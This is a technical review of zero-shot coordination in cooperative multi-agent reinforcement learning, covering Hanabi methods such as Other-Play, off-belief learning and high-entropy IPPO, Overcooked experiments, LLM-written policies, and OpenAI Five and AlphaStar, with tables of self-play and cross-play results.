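"We both play 1" is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if every partner shares it. Self-play scores a team on the partners it trained with, which gives 2 here. Cross-play scores agents from separate runs when they are put together, which gives −2. For two joint policies π and ρ, with J for the expected return and subscripts for the first and second player's part,

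cross-play = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

so each policy fills each seat once. Nothing in the rules favors action 1 over action 2. Over many runs about half the teams would choose each, and the average cross-play score would be about 0. A player who chose action 3 would earn 1 whatever the stranger did, but self-play training has no reason to find that choice, because 1 is less than 2.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well at the first meeting with a partner one has never trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) frames it as a problem for several designers who can't consult each other and must each pick a learning rule for their own agent. Researchers usually test for it by running one algorithm several times with different random seeds and measuring cross-play, which is how well agents from different runs play together. *Coding Agents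 Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm whose own runs can't cooperate with each other is unlikely to cooperate with other partners, but one whose runs do cooperate may still do badly with them. Ad hoc teamplay is a broader test in which partners can be people or agents trained by any method.

### Why a hint in Hanabi means more than its words

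A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the other's hand but not their own. The players try to build a stack in each color from 1 to 5, and they score a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens. A hint identifies all of the partner's cards of one color or rank. Discarding a card or playing a 5 returns a token. The team loses one of its three lives for each card played out of order, and it scores 0 if it loses all three.

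Hint tokens are too scarce for players to name the color and rank of every card, so good players look for the intention behind a hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who points out a green card. Literally, the hint shows only that the card is green, but if the players have agreed to give color hints only for cards that are ready to play, it also means "play this one". Even not playing such a card can then become a signal.

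Agents that train together can agree on odd conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play the first card from the left". Hu and colleagues found a pair of agents from different runs that could not understand each other's hints. One hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card", a misunderstanding that can lose the team a life.

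The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best learning method for Hanabi at the time, averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where twelve agents that differed in random seed and sometimes in network size were paired with one another.

### Other-Play shuffles the colors

Other-Play, the first remedy Hu and colleagues proposed, uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the payoff game above, swapping actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry. In Hanabi the five colors are interchangeable, but the ranks are not, because players must play cards in rank order.

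Ordinary self-play trains the joint policy to maximize J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play trains it to maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the payoff game, "both play 1" now earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0, while "both play 3" still earns 1, so the Other-Play policy is to play 3.

In each Hanabi training game, the program randomly shuffles the color names for each agent separately, so when one agent hints "blue", its partner may see "red". A rule such as "blue means play the leftmost card" can't develop, because the color the partner sees changes from game to game. Hu and colleagues added this shuffle to SAD, with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts which of its cards are playable.

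| Training method | With the training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely change across the four rows, so they did not reveal the difference. The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it ties an agent's decisions to what the hints literally show.

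Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before the team lost its last life. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a fairly good cross-play score did not mean it would play well with people.

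Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and it doesn't prevent conventions that still work when the colors are shuffled. One trained agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-belief learning treats past moves as random

Off-belief learning removes the hidden meanings directly. It starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random, and trains a new policy π₁ on the assumption that π₀ made all past moves and π₁ will make all future ones. If a random player hints that a card is green, the card is green, but the choice of hint is no evidence that the card is playable. The agent therefore learns to use only the literal content of a hint. It can still plan to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them.

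Hu and colleagues write the new policy as

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp( Q(a | h) / T )

where h is everything the agent has seen and done, Q is the expected return under the two assumptions, and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the agent favors the best action. They proved that each choice of π₀ and T has exactly one resulting π₁ in games where players take turns. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, up to training errors.

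Training π₁ on Hanabi starts with a second network, which learns to guess a player's hidden hand from games played by π₀. At each step of the main training, the program samples a hand from this network's guess, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply as if the hand were real, and uses the result as the Q-learning target. The process can then be repeated with π₁ in place of π₀. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's moves as level 1 moves, so it learns that a partner tends to hint about useful cards. Each further level adds one step of this reasoning.

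In a toy version, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents used the bulb. In half the runs "on" meant "dog" and in the other half it meant "cat", so pairs from different runs got either 10 or −10. Agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner.

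The Hanabi results below include a bot that imitates human players, which Hu and colleagues trained on games from an online board game site.

| Method | With the training partner | With agents from other runs | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
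| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points in Hanabi, which shows how far a team can get without any conventions. Level 4 agents scored slightly higher in self-play than SAD and almost as high as Other-Play, and they stayed compatible with each other.

K-level reasoning, another remedy, trains each level as the best partner for the level below. Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that it did not produce high cross-play scores. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported competitive scores from training all the levels at the same time, so the earlier failure came from how the method was implemented.

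### An ordinary learner with one setting changed

These remedies suggested that standard algorithms could not coordinate with partners from other training runs in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues showed that plain IPPO can, with a larger entropy bonus. PPO usually includes a small bonus of this kind, which keeps the agent exploring by rewarding policies that spread their probability more evenly over the available actions. They raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 with five players). After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

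| Players | Low entropy, self-play | Low entropy, cross-play | High entropy, self-play | High entropy, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, IPPO with higher entropy beat the paper's own version of off-belief learning, which scored 24.30 in cross-play and took more than 240 compute hours per run, compared with about 40 for IPPO. Low entropy gave slightly better self-play scores in every row of the table, so a researcher who tuned on self-play alone would have picked the setting that fails with partners from other training runs.

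The bonus works because it pulls every run towards even probabilities. A run that happens to lean slightly towards "blue means play" no longer turns that preference into a firm rule, and the policy clearly favours only actions that are good without a private agreement. Forkel and colleagues proved a version of this for policies stored as tables. When the bonus's weight is above some threshold, following the exact policy gradient leads from any starting point to the same policy, which treats symmetrical alternatives alike.

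The theorem does not guarantee a good policy. In the version of the cat-and-dog game that Forkel and colleagues used, Alice can also quit for 1. When revealing the animal costs 3, the method finds the best safe solution. When it costs 8, revealing would still leave a profit of 2, but at the entropy needed to prevent private signals, Bob guesses so erratically that Alice quits rather than risk the payment. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

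### Partners from other algorithms, and people

Agents that play well with other runs of their own algorithm may still do poorly with agents trained by other algorithms. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) confirmed that agents trained with off-belief learning did poorly when paired with ordinary independent Q-learners or VDN agents. To test how fast agents could adapt, they let a trained agent keep learning with an unfamiliar partner whose policy stayed fixed. They measured adaptation regret, the total number of points by which the agent's games fall short of 25, so an agent that scores 15 in each of 100 games has a regret of 1,000.

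The agents needed millions of games to adapt, though a person can begin to adjust within a single game. Plain independent Q-learning often adapted as quickly as off-belief learning at first. With the most varied set of partners, the two performed equally at the start, independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games of adaptation, and off-belief learning overtook it only after 200,000. Agents trained with Other-Play did worse than the same algorithms without it. Faster learning rates and smaller replay buffers helped, but no method adapted in fewer than thousands of games. None of the methods had trained for quick adaptation, so the result shows a skill that the zero-shot work had neglected rather than a flaw in the game.

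People mostly use conventions they learned from other people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community whose members follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies. The two-player games they released had an average score of 23.37 points. The researchers trained bots to imitate these players and then improved them with IPPO, with a penalty for departing from the human style of play. Other researchers can test their agents with the bots through a server, for 1,000 games registered in advance, but can't download the bots, which prevents them from training their agents on the test partners.

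In 2026, Chirra and colleagues used these bots and one that follows the basic H-group conventions to compare earlier methods with coding agents. Here, a coding agent is a large language model that writes a policy as a computer program. It has up to two hours to test versions in self-play, without access to the internet or the game's source code, and must aim for a program that cooperates with unfamiliar partners. The program then plays without the language model.

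| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the H-group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
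| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy IPPO had nearly perfect cross-play but did no better than the low-entropy version with human-like partners. Its runs all converge on the same policy, but that policy is unfamiliar to human players. The hybrid in the last row is a neural network trained by high-entropy IPPO, with a penalty for departing from a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the H-group conventions. It scored higher with the H-group bot than the 21.05 that bot scores with itself.

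In Hanabi, new learning algorithms and settings fixed the failure in cross-play between runs of the same method, raising scores from 2.52 to above 24 with no change to the rules. The failure came from training, which rewarded any signal that the current partner understood.

Critics of the benchmark can reply that the solved problem was too narrow, since high-entropy IPPO meets the usual test but scores only 4.41 with a bot that follows the H-group conventions used by human players. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a task itself needs re-evaluation if agents can succeed at it through brittle conventions. Defenders of the algorithms can answer that nobody could deduce the H-group conventions from the rules of Hanabi, so a low score with that bot partly measures missing information. The two rows for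 Claude Fable 5.1 support this, because the written conventions alone raised its score from 14.87 to 20.25. It is less certain how much of this carries over to real people. Nekoei and colleagues cite a study in which people scored as well with an Other-Play agent as with a hand-written one but strongly preferred the hand-written one, partly because they felt little mutual understanding with the Other-Play agent.

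### Overcooked and the imperfect partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked to test cooperation with people. Two cooks move around a small grid of counters, pots and dispensers. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup onto a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The game has five kitchen layouts, which require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, they do best by passing onions over a counter.

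Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail here because it trains an agent to count on a perfect partner. Such an agent may choose a plan that scores 8 if the partner does the right thing and 1 if not, and people often do something else. This problem does not arise in competitive games like chess, where an opponent's errors only make things easier.

To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. They used one as a training partner for a PPO agent and the other as a stand-in for a human in the tests. PPO agents trained by self-play or in a population scored very well with themselves but much worse with the human stand-in, often struggling to match a plain imitation of human play. The agent trained with the first model did much better with the stand-in. Part of the drop in score came from the stand-in's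 own mistakes, but an agent trained directly with the stand-in showed that a much higher score was possible.

They repeated the test on two layouts with a planner that does no learning. It computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, and replans after seeing what the partner did. The planner also did well when paired with itself and badly with the stand-in, largely because it expected the partner to move optimally. A wrong assumption about the partner can therefore cause this failure even without a learning algorithm. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people, and the agent trained on human data did better than the others on most layouts.

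*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a later study of 25 people, tested CoMeDi, an agent trained to cope with a range of conventions. On the Coordination Ring layout, CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human partner.

### States the agents had never seen

These failures looked like the ones in Hanabi, and many researchers used Overcooked to test methods for coordinating with strangers. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected a different cause: the agents could do every step of making soup, but failed when the kitchen didn't look like any they had seen in training. When a person played with the published agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

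Their Button Game isolates this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always tell the animal from whether the number is odd or even, so they don't need to agree on which button to press. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

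To find out which problem Overcooked has, Gessler and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in ordinary self-play and ten with state augmentation:

1. They let every pair of agents in the group play together and saved every tenth state of the game.
2. They trained each agent in self-play as before, but started every episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. They repeated this ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same.

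Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. They only saw the kinds of situation that mixed pairs get into.

| Layout | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Augmented, self-play | Augmented, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
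| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination the gap fell from 61 points to 8, and in the other two layouts cross-play scores more than doubled and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the failures come more from poor coverage of states than from incompatible conventions, and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and most layouts have few equally good strategies, so separately trained partners have little to disagree about.

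The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination and weaker elsewhere. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so conventions may still matter there. In the Coordination Ring study with 25 people, 2,349 of the 5,000 situations CoMeDi encountered clearly fitted one particular convention. The method also diagnoses the problem without offering a practical remedy, because it collects its starting states from the agents later used as test partners.

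Researchers who use the original game can reasonably reply that a kitchen that doesn't test conventions can still show that an agent is too rigid to help a human cook. Ordinary agents have almost no cross-play gap in Cramped Room, but Gessler and colleagues watched them stall there when a person did something unusual.

### A kitchen with a secret recipe

OvercookedV2 keeps the cooking and makes the cooks depend on each other's information. Each cook sees only the area nearby. Soups can have different ingredients, and the game draws a recipe at random and shows it on a display that only a nearby cook can see. It can also draw a new recipe after each delivery, penalise wrong soups, and place the cooks at random. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a larger version:

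- In Grounded Coordination, only one cook can see the recipe display. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, at a cost.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks can see whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a signal as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can show the recipe only by what it puts in the pot.

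They tested self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play with shuffled ingredients, and fictitious co-play, which trains one agent to work with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. The table compares these methods' cross-play scores with those of the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Chirra and colleagues. The first column of numbers is ordinary self-play, for reference.

| Layout | Self-play agents with their own partner | Self-play agents with strangers | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra's programs |
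|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 |

Negative scores come from delivering the wrong soup. Self-play agents signalled the recipe, such as by putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and a partner from another training run either stalled or kept cooking the wrong dish. State augmentation, which had nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, left a gap of at least 54 points on every new layout. It helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. Gessler and colleagues kept the method and changed the task, so the new difficulty must come from what they added, above all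 the private information about the recipe.

A new test exposed a failure that the old Overcooked layouts had hidden, and a new kind of learner has since overcome much of it. GPT-6 Astra's programs did well with programs from other runs on all six layouts, and programs by different language models also worked together. The low scores of 2025 were therefore due to the algorithms, not to an impossible benchmark.

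The comparison is unequal because the older methods learned from scratch, while a language model has read a great deal about how people cooperate. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and both Claude models named all of them, but no model could reconstruct one exactly. The programs also cooperated well on two layouts the researchers designed for the study, where IPPO fell from 90 in self-play to 31 in cross-play on one and from 80 to 36 on the other. Memory of the layouts can't explain these results, though general knowledge of how to be a helpful cook probably contributes.

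Chirra and colleagues also gave the same models the objective of maximising their self-play score. The more capable models then scored higher in self-play but had a wider gap between self-play and cross-play. Better learners are better at inventing private signals when those raise the score, so part of the failure in both games comes from the objective researchers chose. Self-play training never rewards the ability to coordinate with strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates that a benchmark must also be designed to test this ability. The original payoffs of Tiny Hanabi, a toy version of the game, allow only one optimal self-play policy, so the study had to change them to make two conventions equally good.

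### Drones that don't mind a new teammate

Unfamiliar partners do not hurt agents' performance in every game. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained teams of two drones and two observers in a simulation called HeMAC. Drones chase moving targets and recharge by catching them. Observers spot targets, which then become visible to nearby drones. LeRoy and Kolb compared IPPO with a separate network for each agent, PPO with one shared network for the drones and another for the observers, and a scheme that repeatedly switched teammates between three learning algorithms during training. They then replaced one agent per episode with an unfamiliar agent trained by a variant of DQN.

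| Method | Usual teammates (standard deviation) | With one unfamiliar teammate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared networks | −4 (25) | 6 (36) |
| IPPO | 125 (142) | 129 (154) |
| Rotating teammates | 153 (157) | 175 (180) |

IPPO performed no worse when a teammate was replaced, and the difference between it and the more elaborate scheme was not statistically significant. The game is the more likely reason that replacing a teammate did no harm. When an observer finds a target, the simulation itself passes on the information, so the team needs no private code for it. LeRoy and Kolb suggest instead that learning alongside changing partners kept IPPO agents from developing a private code, but IPPO agents also learn this way in Hanabi, where they do develop private codes.

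For both successful methods, the spread of the scores is larger than the average, so even a sizable loss would be hard to detect. The shared networks also failed with their own teammates, so their low score with a newcomer is not evidence that their code was too private. To show that IPPO had learned "the game, not the team" in general, LeRoy and Kolb would have needed a version of HeMAC in which observers must signal what they see.

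## Dota 2 and a single-agent algorithm at very large scale

The drones in HeMAC needed no private code because the simulation passed information between teammates. The video game Dota 2 does much the same for its players, and the best-known argument that teams need no special learning algorithm comes from this game. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI trained it with PPO, a single-agent algorithm, using an enormous amount of computing power.

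### How OpenAI Five learned

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map. Each player controls one hero, collects gold and experience to make it stronger, and tries to destroy a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that acted every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. At each step, a hero's network received some 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

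One neural network with about 159 million parameters played all five heroes. The system ran five copies of it with shared parameters, each with its own memory and an extra input that identified its hero. The network also estimated values from the same information it used to choose actions. That makes the method closer to IPPO than to MAPPO, although the difference is smaller in Dota 2 because each hero sees almost everything its team sees.

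The network learned by playing against itself. The current version played both sides in 80% of games and faced an older version in the other 20%. Playing older versions keeps an agent from forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer uses. The program gave every past version a score and lowered it whenever the current agent beat that version, so the agent more often faced the versions it still struggled to beat.

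A win earned each hero 5 points, but a single reward after 20,000 decisions is hard to learn from. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.

These extra rewards raise the question of who should receive them. If only the hero who earned the gold is paid, it has no reason to help the others. If all five share the payment, the credit-assignment problem returns. A setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), moves between the two:

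r = (1 − τ) ρ + τ ρ̄

Here ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and r is the reward the hero trains on. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others receive 0.06 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2.

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small tests, agents learned fastest with τ at 0 at the very beginning, and 0.5 was best once they had some skill. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, since the team's success is the real goal, but their tests covered only early training.

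### What the computing power bought

Training began on 30 June 2018 and took 180 days spread over ten months. By the match against the champions, updating the network had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). These updates were roughly 30% of the total compute. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the system had experienced about 45,000 years of play.

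OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OG was no longer the strongest team by then, and Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking placed it eleventh, but he did not think this mattered much because OpenAI Five had also beaten other professionals. The following weekend, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play started. Without those, it still won 99%.

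OpenAI had chosen Dota 2 because it seemed beyond existing algorithms. The company expected to need new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into subtasks, but concluded that it had needed scale instead. A second run, Rerun, supports this. It started from scratch with the final settings, took two months and about a fifth of the first run's computing power, and beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

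However, the doubts that scale removed were mainly about very long games, which are a problem for a single learner too. Hierarchical methods are designed to handle long tasks, not cooperation with teammates. OpenAI also did not compare PPO with an algorithm designed for teams. Berner and colleagues considered Q-learning, evolutionary methods and other policy-gradient methods early in the project, and PPO was the first to make progress. The result shows that PPO was enough for this game with this much training, but a team algorithm might have needed far less experience.

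### What the five heroes shared

In Dota 2, all five players on a team see whatever is near any of the team's units and buildings, and enemy movements elsewhere are hidden from all of them. The five copies therefore received almost identical inputs, apart from a few items such as distances to the hero, the nearby terrain and the hero's own last action. Before the memory stage, the system also pooled part of each copy's processed input with the others', so that every copy could use it if needed. Berner and colleagues never tested whether this pooling mattered.

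OpenAI Five's agents therefore had almost none of the private information that makes a Dec-POMDP so hard. They had to guess what their enemies were doing, as a lone player would, but hardly ever what their teammates had seen.

The teammates were also copies from one training run, so all five heroes developed the same habits. Their wins therefore can't show whether they relied on private conventions, as the Hanabi agents did.

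OpenAI also simplified the game. The system played 17 of the 117 heroes and did without items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules bought the items, chose which abilities to improve and steered the courier that delivers purchases. The small pool also made it easier to choose heroes before the game. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two teams, compared with more than 20 quadrillion for all 117, so OpenAI could compute the network's predicted chance of winning for each pairing and pick heroes accordingly. In the first game against OG, this estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first choice.

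It is unclear how much harder the full game would have been. In a test of early training, learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent reached only about the 95th percentile of human players with those heroes, and its progress was too slow for it to be ready for the match against OG.

### Games with human teammates

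At the event in April 2019, people also played alongside the bots. The networks had trained only with copies of themselves, and OpenAI was surprised that mixed teams worked, having assumed they would require separate training. Testers said they felt supported and enjoyed the games. A commentator who took part said a bot's hero had died trying to help her.

This success at playing with strangers fits the explanation from shared information. A bot can see where its human teammate is and what that person is attacking, so it needs no secret signal to join in. Training also included random combinations of heroes and random changes to their strength, which prepared the network for unusual situations like those in which the Overcooked agents failed.

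Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the public played 35,466 cooperative games that weekend, almost five times the number of competitive ones, but the published tally gave no win rate for them. It therefore doesn't show how much worse a team does when a person replaces one of the five copies of the bot, which is the figure that corresponds to cross-play in Hanabi.

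### The games it lost

Berner and colleagues list the major matches against strong human teams. These are the ones from August 2018 onwards.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
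| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

The audience picked OpenAI Five's heroes in the game that the commentators won. A third party chose the line-ups for the two games that OpenAI Five lost in late August at The International, the championship tournament. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

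All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes, while the three wins that month took less than 25. At that stage, the heroes tended to fight in large groups rather than gather resources, which either won games quickly or left the team unable to recover. The Wire observed that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although a team has to spread out to hold an advantage on such a large map.

This was a failure of teamwork, since five players who stay together give up the gold elsewhere on the map. Berner and colleagues had noticed the habit and tried to break it by assigning heroes to parts of the map and penalising them for leaving. A later test found that the penalty made little difference. The final system, which had eight times as much training as the version that played at The International, moved its heroes around the map more often than people do and gathered resources when it was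 behind. More training seems to have corrected this fault, though OpenAI changed other parts of the system over the same months.

OpenAI Five had weaknesses. It lost 42 public games to 29 teams, one of which beat it ten times in a row. ONE Esports attributed that streak to split-pushing, in which players attack buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. After OG lost to OpenAI Five, OG's captain, N0tail, predicted that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. People adjust to an opponent after a few games, whereas OpenAI Five learned from thousands of years of play. Still, its overall record suggests that these weaknesses were rare, and GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

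### AlphaStar had one commander

Later in 2019 DeepMind published AlphaStar, which played the full game of StarCraft II, including the economy that SMAC leaves out, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The paper, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, is titled *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, but a single network, not a team of agents, commanded the entire army. At each step the network chose an action and any subset of its units to carry it out, from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. The units had no observations or policies of their own.

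The several agents were opponents. Plain self-play can go round in circles, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains with rock-paper-scissors: an agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone and faced their most difficult opponents most often.
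- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league, including its past members.

In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 1,824 for those trained in the full league. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, which alone made it better than 84% of players. It therefore needed more than a plain algorithm and scale, but the additions were there to handle rivals and find good strategies. One controller saw everything its side could see and chose every move, so AlphaStar faced none of the difficulties of a team. This makes it weak evidence, for either side of the argument, about learners that must act together.

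### Large team games since then

Recent work has added more evidence for self-play than for teams. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held first place in the public one-on-one ranking of an online strategy game during a two-month trial. It reached a superhuman level with less help than AlphaStar had, because it trained without human examples, extra rewards or a population of opponents. Its simulator supports two-against-two games, but the study left learning in teams to future work.

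The closest successors to OpenAI Five play Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type with a smaller map and shorter matches. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that one system handled 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five, and chose them by searching over possible line-ups. This weakens the suspicion that the approach works only with a very small pool of heroes. However, the evaluation in *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (2026) used eight line-ups drawn from only six heroes. Neither result involves teammates from different training runs.

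In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a plan for xAI's model Grok 5 to play the best human team in League of Legends, another game of this type, during 2026. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that the model would watch the game through a camera, with its reactions and clicks limited to human speed. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. Plaat's October 2026 textbook still describes teams of people and computers as a goal of games research.

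### Which difficulties scale removed

Scale did reduce one difficulty specific to teams, credit assignment, because the noise in a shared reward averages out over enough games. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the extra rewards, leaving only the one for winning or losing. The team learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently.

Non-stationarity also became manageable, partly through careful engineering. The system learned from batches of up to three million time steps and changed the network only slightly each time. Training slowed significantly when the data came from a network about eight versions out of date, and using each sample two or three times could halve the speed. Yu and colleagues later found that heavy reuse of data also hurt PPO in StarCraft battles. To keep its data fresh, OpenAI needed a huge number of simulated games,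 which a robot team in a warehouse does not have. Berner and colleagues accordingly limit their prediction to two-team contests that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies.

The Dota 2 result does not show whether scale can overcome the difficulties of private information and unfamiliar partners, because the game and the training removed them before learning began. More self-play would not obviously help with either, and in Hanabi, near-perfect self-play scores did not carry over to unfamiliar partners.

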